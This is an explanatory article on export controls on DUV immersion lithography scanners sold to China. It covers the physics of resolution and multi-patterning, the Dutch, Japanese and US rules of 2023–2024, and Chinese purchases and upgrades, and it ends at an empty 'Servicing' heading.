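# Export controls on DUV immersion lithography scanners

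## Immersion scanners and the proposal to restrict them, 2019 to 2022

Export controls on immersion scanners are government limits, aimed mainly at China, on the sale and in some cases the repair of these chip-printing machines. An immersion scanner prints circuit patterns by shining deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through a film of water. It is also called a DUV immersion tool, or an ArF immersion tool after the argon fluoride laser that supplies the light. It is one generation behind the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which uses 13.5 nm light and which Chinese firms have been unable to buy since 2019.

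Japan, the Netherlands and the United States restricted the better immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024, and a bill before the US Congress in December 2026 would stop sales to all of China. Immersion scanners are in dispute because chipmakers can use them to make chips that officials in 2019 expected to require EUV, by exposing the same layer several times. The proposal to restrict immersion scanners as well as EUV scanners dates from January 2021, a year and a half before the public learned of a Chinese chip made this way.

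### What a scanner does

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the scanner prints the pattern for each layer. *Lithography principles*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of these machines, describes the scanner as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask carrying the pattern, and lenses shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which is coated with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Once the wafer is full, other machines etch the pattern into the material under the photoresist, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer.

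Light blurs when it has to draw details much smaller than its own wavelength. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives the limit:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. In air it cannot exceed 1.0. Water bends light more strongly than air does, so a film of water between lens and wafer lifts that ceiling. When ASML announced an immersion scanner for high-volume production in *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005), the aperture jumped from 0.93 to 1.2, and the best immersion machines now reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. The remaining term, k1, stands for everything else in the process, such as the photoresist and the way the light strikes the mask. Physics forbids a k1 below 0.25, and a good factory gets to about 0.28. For an immersion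 scanner that gives:

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Even a perfect process, at 0.25, would only reduce this to about 36 nm. A shorter wavelength reduces it much further. At the same k1, an EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33 reaches about 11 nm.

The 40 nm is the width of one line, or of the gap beside it, so the distance from one line to the next (the pitch) is about 80 nm. A node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its number is a label that no longer measures anything, so pitch is a better guide. The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2* gives 34 nm and 36 nm as the tightest pitches in Intel's 10 nm node, which is roughly equivalent to other firms' 7 nm. The smallest pitch that a single immersion exposure can print is more than twice as large.

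### Multi-patterning

Chipmakers close the gap with multi-patterning, which builds one layer from several exposures or processing steps. In the simplest version, each mask carries only some of the features, spaced widely enough for a single exposure, and the overlaid patterns form the full set (EE Journal, 2014). In this process, called litho-etch-litho-etch, the chipmaker exposes the first mask and etches its lines, recoats the wafer, exposes the second mask so that its lines fall in the gaps, and etches again. In theory this halves the pitch, but Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* (2016) puts the reduction at only 30 per cent, which would take 80 nm to 56 nm. The second pattern never lands exactly where it should, and the trade site SemiWiki put the error that designers had to allow for at roughly 10 nm.

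Another family of methods divides the pattern by depositing and etching films. The scanner prints one set of widely spaced lines. The chipmaker deposits a thin film over them, etches it back until it remains only on the two side walls of each line, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every line, at half the original pitch, which serve as the template for etching the layer. The method is called self-aligned double patterning because the film's thickness sets the position of the walls, so no second exposure has to be aligned with the first. Repeating the film step on the walls doubles their number again. This quadruple version takes one lithography step and two film depositions, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*. The Chip Collective calculates that a pitch of 82 nm becomes 41 nm after one doubling and about 21 nm after two, comfortably finer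 than a 7 nm chip needs. The blogger chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, puts the minimum pitch for an immersion scanner at 19 nm, and found patent applications in which SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, aimed at 24 nm.

To turn long parallel lines into a circuit, the chipmaker has to cut them into segments and connect them to the layers above and below, and these cuts and connections need their own exposures. A real process therefore mixes patterning methods. Tech Design Forum's *The road to 7nm sees patterning multiply* describes a 7 nm scheme from IBM and the design-software firm Cadence that uses quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and the first metal layer, double patterning for the gates, and several rounds of litho-etch for small metal straps.

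Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on another. It was always important between layers, but with multi-patterning it also determines the shape of a single layer, because each added exposure has to line up with the ones before it. If two interleaved exposures are meant to leave 20 nm gaps between neighbouring lines and the second lands 5 nm to one side, the gaps will be 15 nm and 25 nm, which changes the circuit's electrical behaviour. This is why the governments that later set limits for immersion scanners chose overlay as a criterion.

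A chipmaker can improve overlay by spending more time and money. Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the industry, describes three ways to do so in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023). First, a factory can keep a wafer on the same scanner for all the exposures of a layer. The normal practice of sending it to whichever matched machine is free nearly doubles the error. Second, the factory can measure more points on each wafer. Third, it can inspect the pattern while it is still only in the photoresist, strip off a bad one, and print it again with corrections. A factory that reprints 30 per cent of its wafers needs 30 per cent more scanners.

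The extra steps also take more factory time. In 2016, ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion and multi-patterning, compared with 9 with EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, gives more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7 nm chip, with a dozen or so critical layers needing double or quadruple patterning. The two counts evidently cover different things. The report estimates that a Chinese factory spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on a wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV. The extra steps also reduce yield, the share of chips that work, because each step can spoil the wafer. If each of 25 extra steps ruined 1 per cent of the chips, more than a fifth would be lost.

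These penalties are higher costs, which a commercial chipmaker would avoid if it had the choice. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion scanners alone and added EUV in a later version of the node.

### The Dutch decision on EUV

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and, by AEI's figures, ships 90 per cent of immersion scanners. Nikon of Japan is a distant second. The Dutch government can therefore largely determine which scanners China is able to buy. In 2018 it licensed ASML to sell an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC.

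Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) describes what followed, based on accounts from people who knew of the effort. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, then 25 per cent for this kind of product. The Commerce Department audited the EUV scanner and, according to one source, found that its US content was below that threshold. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, US officials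 gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands.

The decision did not cover immersion scanners. ASML told Reuters that it expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020, with or without the EUV licence, because it was still shipping earlier machines. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) found that the US control list included EUV scanners but not immersion scanners, and that officials approved most licences for listed equipment. According to Graphien, immersion scanners were left off the list because the Commerce Department believed only EUV could make 7 nm chips in volume. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, later judged the EUV denial remarkably successful because it forced China to spend years on expensive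 work on its own machine, but described the older scanners as the loophole it left.

### Khan's proposal of January 2021

Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed closing that gap. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) recommended that the Netherlands and Japan stop selling immersion scanners to Chinese chip factories. He considered the loss of EUV insufficient because, in his account, it had limited China to the 7 nm node, and China's most advanced factories were then at 14 nm and could still advance considerably.

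He wanted China to keep buying its advanced chips from the United States and its allies, because this would give them leverage over particular uses, such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. Exports for peaceful commercial purposes would continue. The United States and its allies would lose this leverage if China had its own advanced factories. He also wanted to keep advanced production in allied countries, where Chinese subsidies threatened to displace it.

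Much of the argument rested on AI. Each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area and lowers the cost of a given amount of computation. Training a large AI system takes so much computation that the difference between nodes determines whether a chip is worth using. Khan observed that makers of AI chips typically needed nodes of 16 nm or below to compete.

Khan offered several packages of controls. The simplest was "lithography only". The Netherlands and Japan would block exports of EUV and immersion scanners, Japan would also block the machines that apply and develop the photoresist, and the United States and Germany would ensure that controls covered parts for EUV scanners. Khan liked this option because it was precise and needed few partners. A factory without scanners for a given node has no reason to buy the rest of the production line, so licensing officers would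 not have to track hundreds of other tools.

Khan also compared four thresholds for how much to restrict. Under each, China would lose access to equipment for the threshold node and all finer nodes. The spending figures cover all chipmaking equipment, including scanners.

| Threshold | Equipment that defines it | Cost of the chips left to China, against 5 nm | Projected Chinese spending affected, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
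|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion scanners | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term; China already had large capacity |
| 28 nm | Immersion scanners required | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | EUV scanners required | Under 2 times | None | Effective in the long term, but perhaps with too little effect on China's capacity |

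He called a 45 nm threshold the boldest choice, thought 28 nm or 16 nm more sustainable, and kept 5 nm as a fallback. He expected American, Japanese and Dutch firms to lose about $6.3 billion in gross margin over two years with a 28 nm threshold and $920 million with a 16 nm one. He suggested research funding to match those losses.

Khan described lithography as highly specific to particular nodes. That is true between EUV and immersion but much less true within the immersion range, because the same scanner that prints a 28 nm chip in one exposure per layer can print a 7 nm chip in several. This has been a difficulty for the policy ever since. A government that wants to stop only the advanced chips must either refuse the scanner to everyone, which would also end the 28 nm business, or trust that a scanner sold to one factory will not be used for another purpose. Khan thought the second option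 workable for other kinds of equipment. He saw little risk of diversion because the tools fill whole rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install.

Khan wanted a presumption of denial for every sale to a Chinese chip factory, meaning that officials would refuse a license unless the applicant showed good reason to approve it. He would have allowed exemptions for foreign-owned factories already in China, and he wanted Congress to oversee the decisions. The United States normally judged applications case by case, which in his view meant approving them. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Nearly all the tools used for those chips can also be used at 14 nm, so nearly all fell under the more lenient case-by-case standard.

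He also wanted all the producing countries to act together or not at all, because Chinese buyers would turn to the United States' competitors if it acted alone. He expected agreement to be slow in the existing international forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 members including Russia, so he proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries.

Khan proposed controlling technical data as well as machines, which he said would prevent foreign firms from repairing equipment China had already imported. China might then fail to maintain its 14 nm or even its 28 nm capacity. He called this speculative, and said that the machines could take years to fall into disrepair and that Chinese factories were stockpiling. Without controls on the data, however, this loss of capacity could not happen, because American, Japanese and Dutch firms would continue the repairs.

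Khan named two main weaknesses in the lithography-only plan. The first was that the Dutch might refuse, in which case he proposed that the United States and Japan restrict other tools instead. The second was that China might spend billions of dollars a year on lithography if that were the only thing it lacked. The leading Chinese scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was already planning an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips. Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading machines, and noted that a prototype can take years to become a commercial product. Still, he saw a case for restricting all the critical chipmaking tools at once. China would then have to replace all of them at the same time, and the United States, which makes no immersion scanners, would be giving up sales of its own while asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs.

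### The Commission's endorsement

Two months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, endorsed the same idea. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) urged the State and Commerce Departments to align American, Dutch and Japanese policy, and called for presumptive denial of licences to China for EUV and immersion scanners, which it described together as equipment for chips at 16 nm and below. The commissioners favoured controls on hardware because they expected controls on AI algorithms, which were widely available, to fail. They wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Like Khan, they expected the repair problem to wear down China's older factories. Their endnotes cite his brief, so the recommendation brought his argument to a more powerful audience but is not independent support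 for it.

Paul van Gerven, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* (2021), reminded Dutch readers that EUV scanners were still the only ones restricted. This remained the case into 2022.

### SMIC's 7 nm chip

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and how, reported on a processor from a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining machine. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have made the chip with 7 nm technology. The firm called the chip the most advanced SMIC product it had seen and said it "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with dense logic and memory. A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. A second report based on further analysis, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*,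 described similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process and treated SMIC's use of 7 nm technology as settled.

Specialists disagreed about whether to call SMIC's chip 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared the key dimensions and found that SMIC's transistor fins were spaced more loosely than those in TSMC's 10 nm process, while the gate and metal spacing matched. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, preferred "near-7nm" and wrote that people in the industry had fully expected the chip. It was also consistent with Khan's earlier prediction of about how far SMIC could get without EUV.

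A single chip was enough to establish that a Chinese factory could reach the 7 nm class without EUV, but not to determine how many SMIC could make or at what yield. The phrase "without access to western equipment" in TechInsights' second title overstates the case. SMIC lacked the most advanced Western equipment, but it had legally bought foreign immersion scanners.

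## The Japanese, Dutch and American controls of 2023 and 2024

When TechInsights identified SMIC's 7 nm chip in July 2022, Chinese chipmakers could buy immersion scanners without a Dutch or Japanese licence. Over the next two and a half years, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all introduced export controls on these machines. Their limits have since converged, but at first the same type of scanner could need a licence to leave Japan and not to leave the Netherlands.

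### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), in which BIS revised the equipment provisions a year later, describes the original restrictions. The new list of controlled machines covered only equipment for depositing metal films, not scanners. A separate provision required a licence for anything under US jurisdiction that was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nm and below, or any design whose transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Memory chips had separate limits.

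The words "under US jurisdiction" excluded most scanners because ASML and Nikon build their machines abroad. US law covers such goods under two rules. The de minimis rule, which US officials had first tried to use against the EUV sale, normally requires more than 25 per cent controlled US content. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with US technology or software, however little US content they have. In October 2022 BIS applied this second rule to advanced chips and supercomputers, but not to chipmaking equipment.

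BIS also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment was wholly foreign. This could stop ASML's American engineers from working on its Chinese business, but its Dutch and Chinese employees could continue.

Many companies that commented on the rules objected that the United States had acted alone. They expected foreign firms to design American parts out of their products, which would take business from US suppliers and weaken the controls. BIS replied that it was still seeking international agreement but that the security concerns were too urgent to wait. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls American chipmaking equipment the linchpin of the October policy but adds that other countries have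 capabilities that are extremely hard to replace. Immersion scanners are a clear example, since no American company makes them.

### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the United States while trying to keep a middle position between Washington and Beijing. When Japan announced its list of controlled equipment that March, its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the move was neither a ban nor coordinated with the United States.

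The rules that followed are the best evidence of what the officials agreed. All three countries use the same formula for a scanner's resolution, with the same constant and the same limit, and the Dutch and American texts set the same overlay limit, to the hundredth of a nanometre. The countries are unlikely to have arrived at these numbers separately.

### The resolution and overlay tests

The formula is the Rayleigh equation with k1 fixed at its physical minimum of 0.25:

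minimum resolvable feature size = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

A scanner falls within the controlled range if its calculated minimum resolvable feature size is 45 nm or less. For 193 nm light, this happens once the numerical aperture exceeds about 1.07, which only an immersion lens can reach. The test therefore separates modern immersion scanners from dry ones, even though immersion is not one of its criteria.

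CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises industry on export controls, reproduces Japan's older and newer entries for scanners side by side in *Lithography Equipment* (2026). Both set the limit at 45 nm, but the older entry uses a constant of 0.35. With that constant, the best immersion scanner comes out at 50 nm instead of 36 nm and falls outside the control. The newer rules cover these machines because their lower constant assumes that a factory can print finer features with the same scanner.

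The overlay test separates more accurate immersion scanners from less accurate ones by "dedicated chuck overlay", which BIS defines as the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern to one that the same machine has already printed. (The chuck holds the wafer.) A smaller number means a more accurate machine, so a limit of 1.50 nm covers scanners at or below that figure and exempts less accurate ones. Overlay between different machines is worse and does not count for this test. Flaherty, in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, describes the 2.5 nm cross-matching figure for ASML's NXT:2000i as the size of the features the machine can create, but it is an alignment error between machines. The resolution, which he also gives, is 38 nm.

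The rules set limits for the scanner itself, regardless of how a factory uses it. A chipmaker can use the techniques that Graphien describes to get better overlay from a scanner just outside the limit, and multi-patterning does not stop working once overlay exceeds 1.50 nm.

### Japan's list, July 2023

Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued the ordinance on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July. METI's *Overview of the Amendments* (2023) says that the controls are meant to prevent military use and that the ministry took other countries' latest controls on such equipment into account. Deposition machines make up 11 of the 23 items. Four are for lithography, and three of those concern EUV: protective films for its masks, machines for making the films, and machines that apply and develop its photoresist.

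The remaining lithography item covers immersion scanners. Under METI's amending ordinance of May 2023, a scanner using light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if the formula gives 45 nm or less. The ordinance had no overlay limit, so it applied to almost every immersion scanner in commercial use, old or new. CISTEC had asked for a limit during the public consultation. Its *Opinion on the Addition of 23 Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) proposed using dedicated chuck overlay, with a future international agreement in mind, but METI did not add a limit.

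The Japanese rule does not name China, and CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the documents, notes that the controls apply to all destinations. But exports to China need individual permission from METI, while 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, have a simpler process, as Jiji Press reported in *Semiconductor Restrictions Take Effect on 23 July* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* reported that SMIC and the memory maker YMTC would not be able to buy the equipment they needed for advanced chips. That claim goes further than the ordinance, which requires a licence but contains no presumption of denial.

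The new rule required Nikon to apply for permission to sell any of its current immersion scanners to China. This was stricter, at least on paper, than the Dutch rule for its larger competitor, ASML, which did not need a Dutch licence for any immersion scanner that July and after September needed one only for the more accurate models.

China objected before the list took effect. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Japan of turning economic and technological issues into weapons and disrupting global supply chains, which she said would "only harm others and harm themselves", according to eeNews Europe's *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions*. By the time the Japanese rules came into force, Beijing had announced its own restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Nordot described these restrictions as apparent retaliation for the American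 controls.

### The Dutch licence requirement, September 2023

The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, published the order in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence to export a scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer, has a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less, and has a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Some accounts confuse the dates or wrongly describe the controls as covering only EUV scanners.

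The Dutch controls covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models. In a March statement reposted on TechPowerUp, ASML had mentioned only its "most advanced" immersion systems and said it did not expect a material effect on its financial outlook. Its June statement, also reposted there, named the NXT:2000i and added that EUV sales were already restricted and that the Dutch government did not control shipments of ASML's other systems. The controls therefore did not apply to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older immersion scanners that ASML was still selling.

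Like Japan's rule, the Dutch one names no country. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), exporters need a licence for any destination outside the European Union. In the explanatory note to the order, the government said it needs to know in advance who will use the equipment and for what, because advanced chips can contribute to weapons. ASML expected the government to decide case by case. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that officials had drafted the order as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting chipmaking unnecessarily.

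The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards. These figures covered scanners, deposition equipment and several other items, and one application need not mean one machine. Even so, the government evidently expected the controls to affect few companies and transactions.

### The American rule of October 2023

A buyer who could not get an NXT:2000i could still turn to the NXT:1980i. BIS covered this model in a rule published in October 2023, most of which took effect on 17 November. The rule added immersion scanners to the US control list in two bands, both with the 45 nm resolution test. The first band uses the Dutch overlay limit of 1.50 nm. The second covers scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, which includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

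Because listing a scanner does not give the United States authority over one built in the Netherlands, BIS set the de minimis share at zero for scanners in the 1.50 to 2.4 nm band that would be used to make advanced logic chips. Any such scanner with controlled American content then needed a US licence. The zero share did not apply to sales for memory production or older logic chips, or to the most accurate scanners, which the Dutch already controlled.

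BIS exempted scanners from the 0% de minimis rule if they came from a country that had put the same equipment on its own control list, reasoning that a second set of controls would be unnecessary. A footnote records that Japan had done so. This exempted Nikon's scanners but not ASML's, because the Dutch list covered only scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. If a scanner first went to a third country without equivalent controls, BIS kept jurisdiction over later shipments from there.

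BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for China, as Khan had proposed. Like Khan, it treated foreign-owned factories differently, and would normally approve sales to companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. It would also normally approve a sale if the buyer could get an equivalent foreign product outside US jurisdiction.

The NXT:1980i shows how much the three countries' controls differed at the end of 2023. Its numerical aperture of 1.35 gives a resolution of about 36 nm, well under the limit of 45 nm, and ASML specifies its dedicated chuck overlay at 1.6 nm. The Japanese row in the table is for a hypothetical scanner with the same specifications exported from Japan, and the other two rows are for a machine exported from the Netherlands.

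| Rules, end of 2023 | Overlay limit | Sale to a Chinese 7 nm factory | Sale to a Chinese 28 nm factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | Japanese licence needed | Japanese licence needed |
| Netherlands | 1.50 nm | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed |
| United States | 2.4 nm | US licence needed if the scanner has any controlled US content; presumption of denial | No US licence needed if controlled US content is 25 per cent or less |

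The machine fell outside the Dutch rule by a tenth of a nanometre. The American rule depended on what the buyer's factory made, which brought back the difficulty of telling a buyer making 28 nm chips from one making 7 nm chips. Exporters asked BIS to publish a list of advanced factories so that they would not each have to investigate their customers. BIS said it would name more of these factories over time, but that exporters could not treat such a list as complete. For chipmaking equipment under US jurisdiction, BIS also required a licence when a supplier did not know whether a factory made advanced chips.

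One commenter doubted that the US government could control a machine once it was in China, and warned that a Chinese chipmaker might resell it to a military producer. BIS answered that such transfers also needed a licence, that suppliers usually had staff on site, and that Chinese import certificates helped officials spot diversion. Khan similarly argues that chipmaking tools are hard to move without the manufacturer noticing. This reasoning addresses the resale of a scanner better than it addresses a change in what the original owner prints.

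### The Dutch decisions of 2024

On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. Both models are newer than the NXT:2000i and already needed licences. The revocation applied to particular shipments under the existing order and did not change the order's technical limits. The order allows the minister to withdraw a licence if the exporter gave wrong information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

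An amending order in the Staatscourant (2024), published on 6 September and in force the next day, extended the Dutch licence requirement to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The government expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that.

The Dutch extension was broader than the American rule in one respect, because it applied whatever the factory made, including 28 nm chips. It also met the condition for the American exception. Because the Netherlands now controlled the same scanners, the zero de minimis share no longer applied to them, and ASML said it would apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. By controlling more machines, the Dutch government regained a decision that Washington had taken from it in 2023. The Dutch order did not include the American presumption of denial,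 so the wider licence requirement did not necessarily mean fewer sales.

Japan changed its rule a day later, on 8 September. METI's *Amendments to Ministerial Ordinances on Security Export Control* (2024) lists the immersion scanner entry among those with revised thresholds, and gives a level playing field with other countries as the reason. The Japanese text in force in April 2026 has an overlay limit of 2.4 nm, so this revision evidently introduced the limit that CISTEC had asked for. The change narrowed the Japanese rule as the Dutch one widened, and ended the difference that had put Nikon at a disadvantage.

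### The American rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, which it had left out two years earlier. The United States now claimed jurisdiction over listed machines bound for China if their makers had used American technology, or if the machines contained chips made with it. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS also added a second version of the rule, which covered a wider range of equipment for deliveries to Chinese factories that it named. It set the de minimis share at zero to match.

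Without exceptions, these rules would have given the US government authority over every immersion scanner bound for China. BIS exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so ASML and Nikon continued to apply to their own governments for export licences. But because the exemption is part of a US regulation, BIS can remove a country from the list without that country's consent.

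## What Chinese chipmakers could still buy, upgrade and have serviced

China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, while three governments were restricting these machines. These shares, based on the number of machines sold, come from an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained sales data from ASML and four other large equipment makers.

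### Buying before the deadlines

Some of this was stockpiling. In November 2023 the economist Sander Tordoir attributed a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a rush for ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Each machine cost tens of millions of euros, he said, enough for the purchases to show up in national trade figures (quoted in Centre for European Reform, *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, 2023). Some equipment makers instead told the House Select Committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, so they shipped orders that Chinese buyers had placed in 2021 and 2022. That explains part of the rise in 2023 but less of the rise in 2024, when Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

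Orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero over the same period. Chinese buyers had moved to the NXT:1980i, the best model they could still get. Until September 2024 ASML needed no Dutch licence to sell it, and the American rule applied only if the buyer's factory made advanced chips. Most buyers said their factories did not.

The committee doubted that the distinction mattered much. Eight companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five equipment makers, and five of the eight were on US restricted lists by 2025. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC had been listed for years. The United States added the other three, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, only in December 2024, after the committee's leaders had warned that they appeared to belong to a network of factories working for Huawei, China's largest chip designer. Until then, suppliers could treat those three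 as ordinary customers.

Listing a company did not necessarily end sales to it either, because a listing binds foreign suppliers only where their goods are under US jurisdiction. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment of all kinds to companies already on a US list. The three American equipment makers together sold such companies $786 million. The committee did not allege that any of these sales broke the law. The US government had approved many sales to SMIC. Of 196 applications one equipment maker filed between 2021 and 2024, officials approved 110 and denied 22.

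WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) estimates about 343 immersion scanners have been delivered to China since 2012, of which 270 are NXT:1980i machines. CTS thinks Chinese firms bought about 90 of that model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. The 2025 figure is surprising because that was the first full year in which the NXT:1980i needed a Dutch licence. If that figure is right, the Dutch government approved enough licences to keep sales of the model level. ASML had said that the new requirement was a technical change and that it expected no effect on its finances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. But WinFuture warns that nobody can check the CTS estimate against ASML's published accounts.

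Those accounts do suggest the buying has since slowed. China made up 41 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33 per cent in 2025, and about 16 per cent of net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The last figure includes servicing, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, and China's share could also have fallen because sales elsewhere grew.

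Chinese chipmakers also have a new domestic source of immersion scanners, Shanghai Aishengna, which has begun production, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Since the end of 2025, Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment domestically, which guarantees the new scanners some customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Upgrades to older machines

Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) reported that Chinese factories making smartphone and AI chips had also raised the performance of older ASML scanners they already owned, such as the NXT:1980i. The main obstacle is overlay, according to Tom's Hardware, and even a small improvement in it can raise yield across dozens of layers.

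Upgrades weaken any control that depends on a machine's specifications at the time of export. If a Chinese factory improved the overlay of an NXT:1980i from 1.6 nm to 1.5 nm, it would have the kind of scanner that the Dutch government has controlled since 2023, without anyone having exported one. Governments can still restrict what goes into the upgrade. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that could reconfigure scanners for multi-patterning, but AEI reports that Chinese engineers continued to develop their own tools to do this.

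AEI also cites a scanner designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm. The source article is about a Chinese-made machine, so the example is evidence of progress in domestic scanners, not of upgrades to Dutch ones.

### The NXT:1965i

Another way around the limits is to sell a scanner that is not accurate enough for them to cover. On 20 April 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to do this by reviving a discontinued immersion scanner, the NXT:1965i. He said shipments to China could start in the fourth quarter of 2026. He expected the scanner to go to advanced factories that support Huawei's AI chips, and named the memory maker CXMT as a customer.

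The American, Dutch and Japanese rules all cover scanners only up to an overlay of 2.4 nm. Moolenaar asked the United States to remove that upper limit, which implies that the NXT:1965i exceeds it. If so, the machine would need no Dutch licence, although the more accurate NXT:1980i does. Moolenaar pointed out that ASML had marketed an earlier version of the NXT:1965i for volume production at nodes below 20 nm. He compared the plan to Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to fall just under an American limit. He wanted the Dutch to treat the NXT:1965i at least as strictly as the NXT:1980i.

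His evidence for the shipping date was a January news report of an analyst's forecast, and it is unclear whether deliveries have begun. ASML's general defence of its Chinese sales is that it follows the rules and cannot be expected to write them. When it was criticised for an earlier sale to a Chinese firm with military ties, ASML said that suppliers cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, and that "national security is the responsibility of governments", according to 3DTested. It also described the equipment in that sale as old technology, unsuitable for state-of-the-art chips. That argument would be weaker for immersion scanners, which SMIC has used to make 7 nm chips.

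### Servicing

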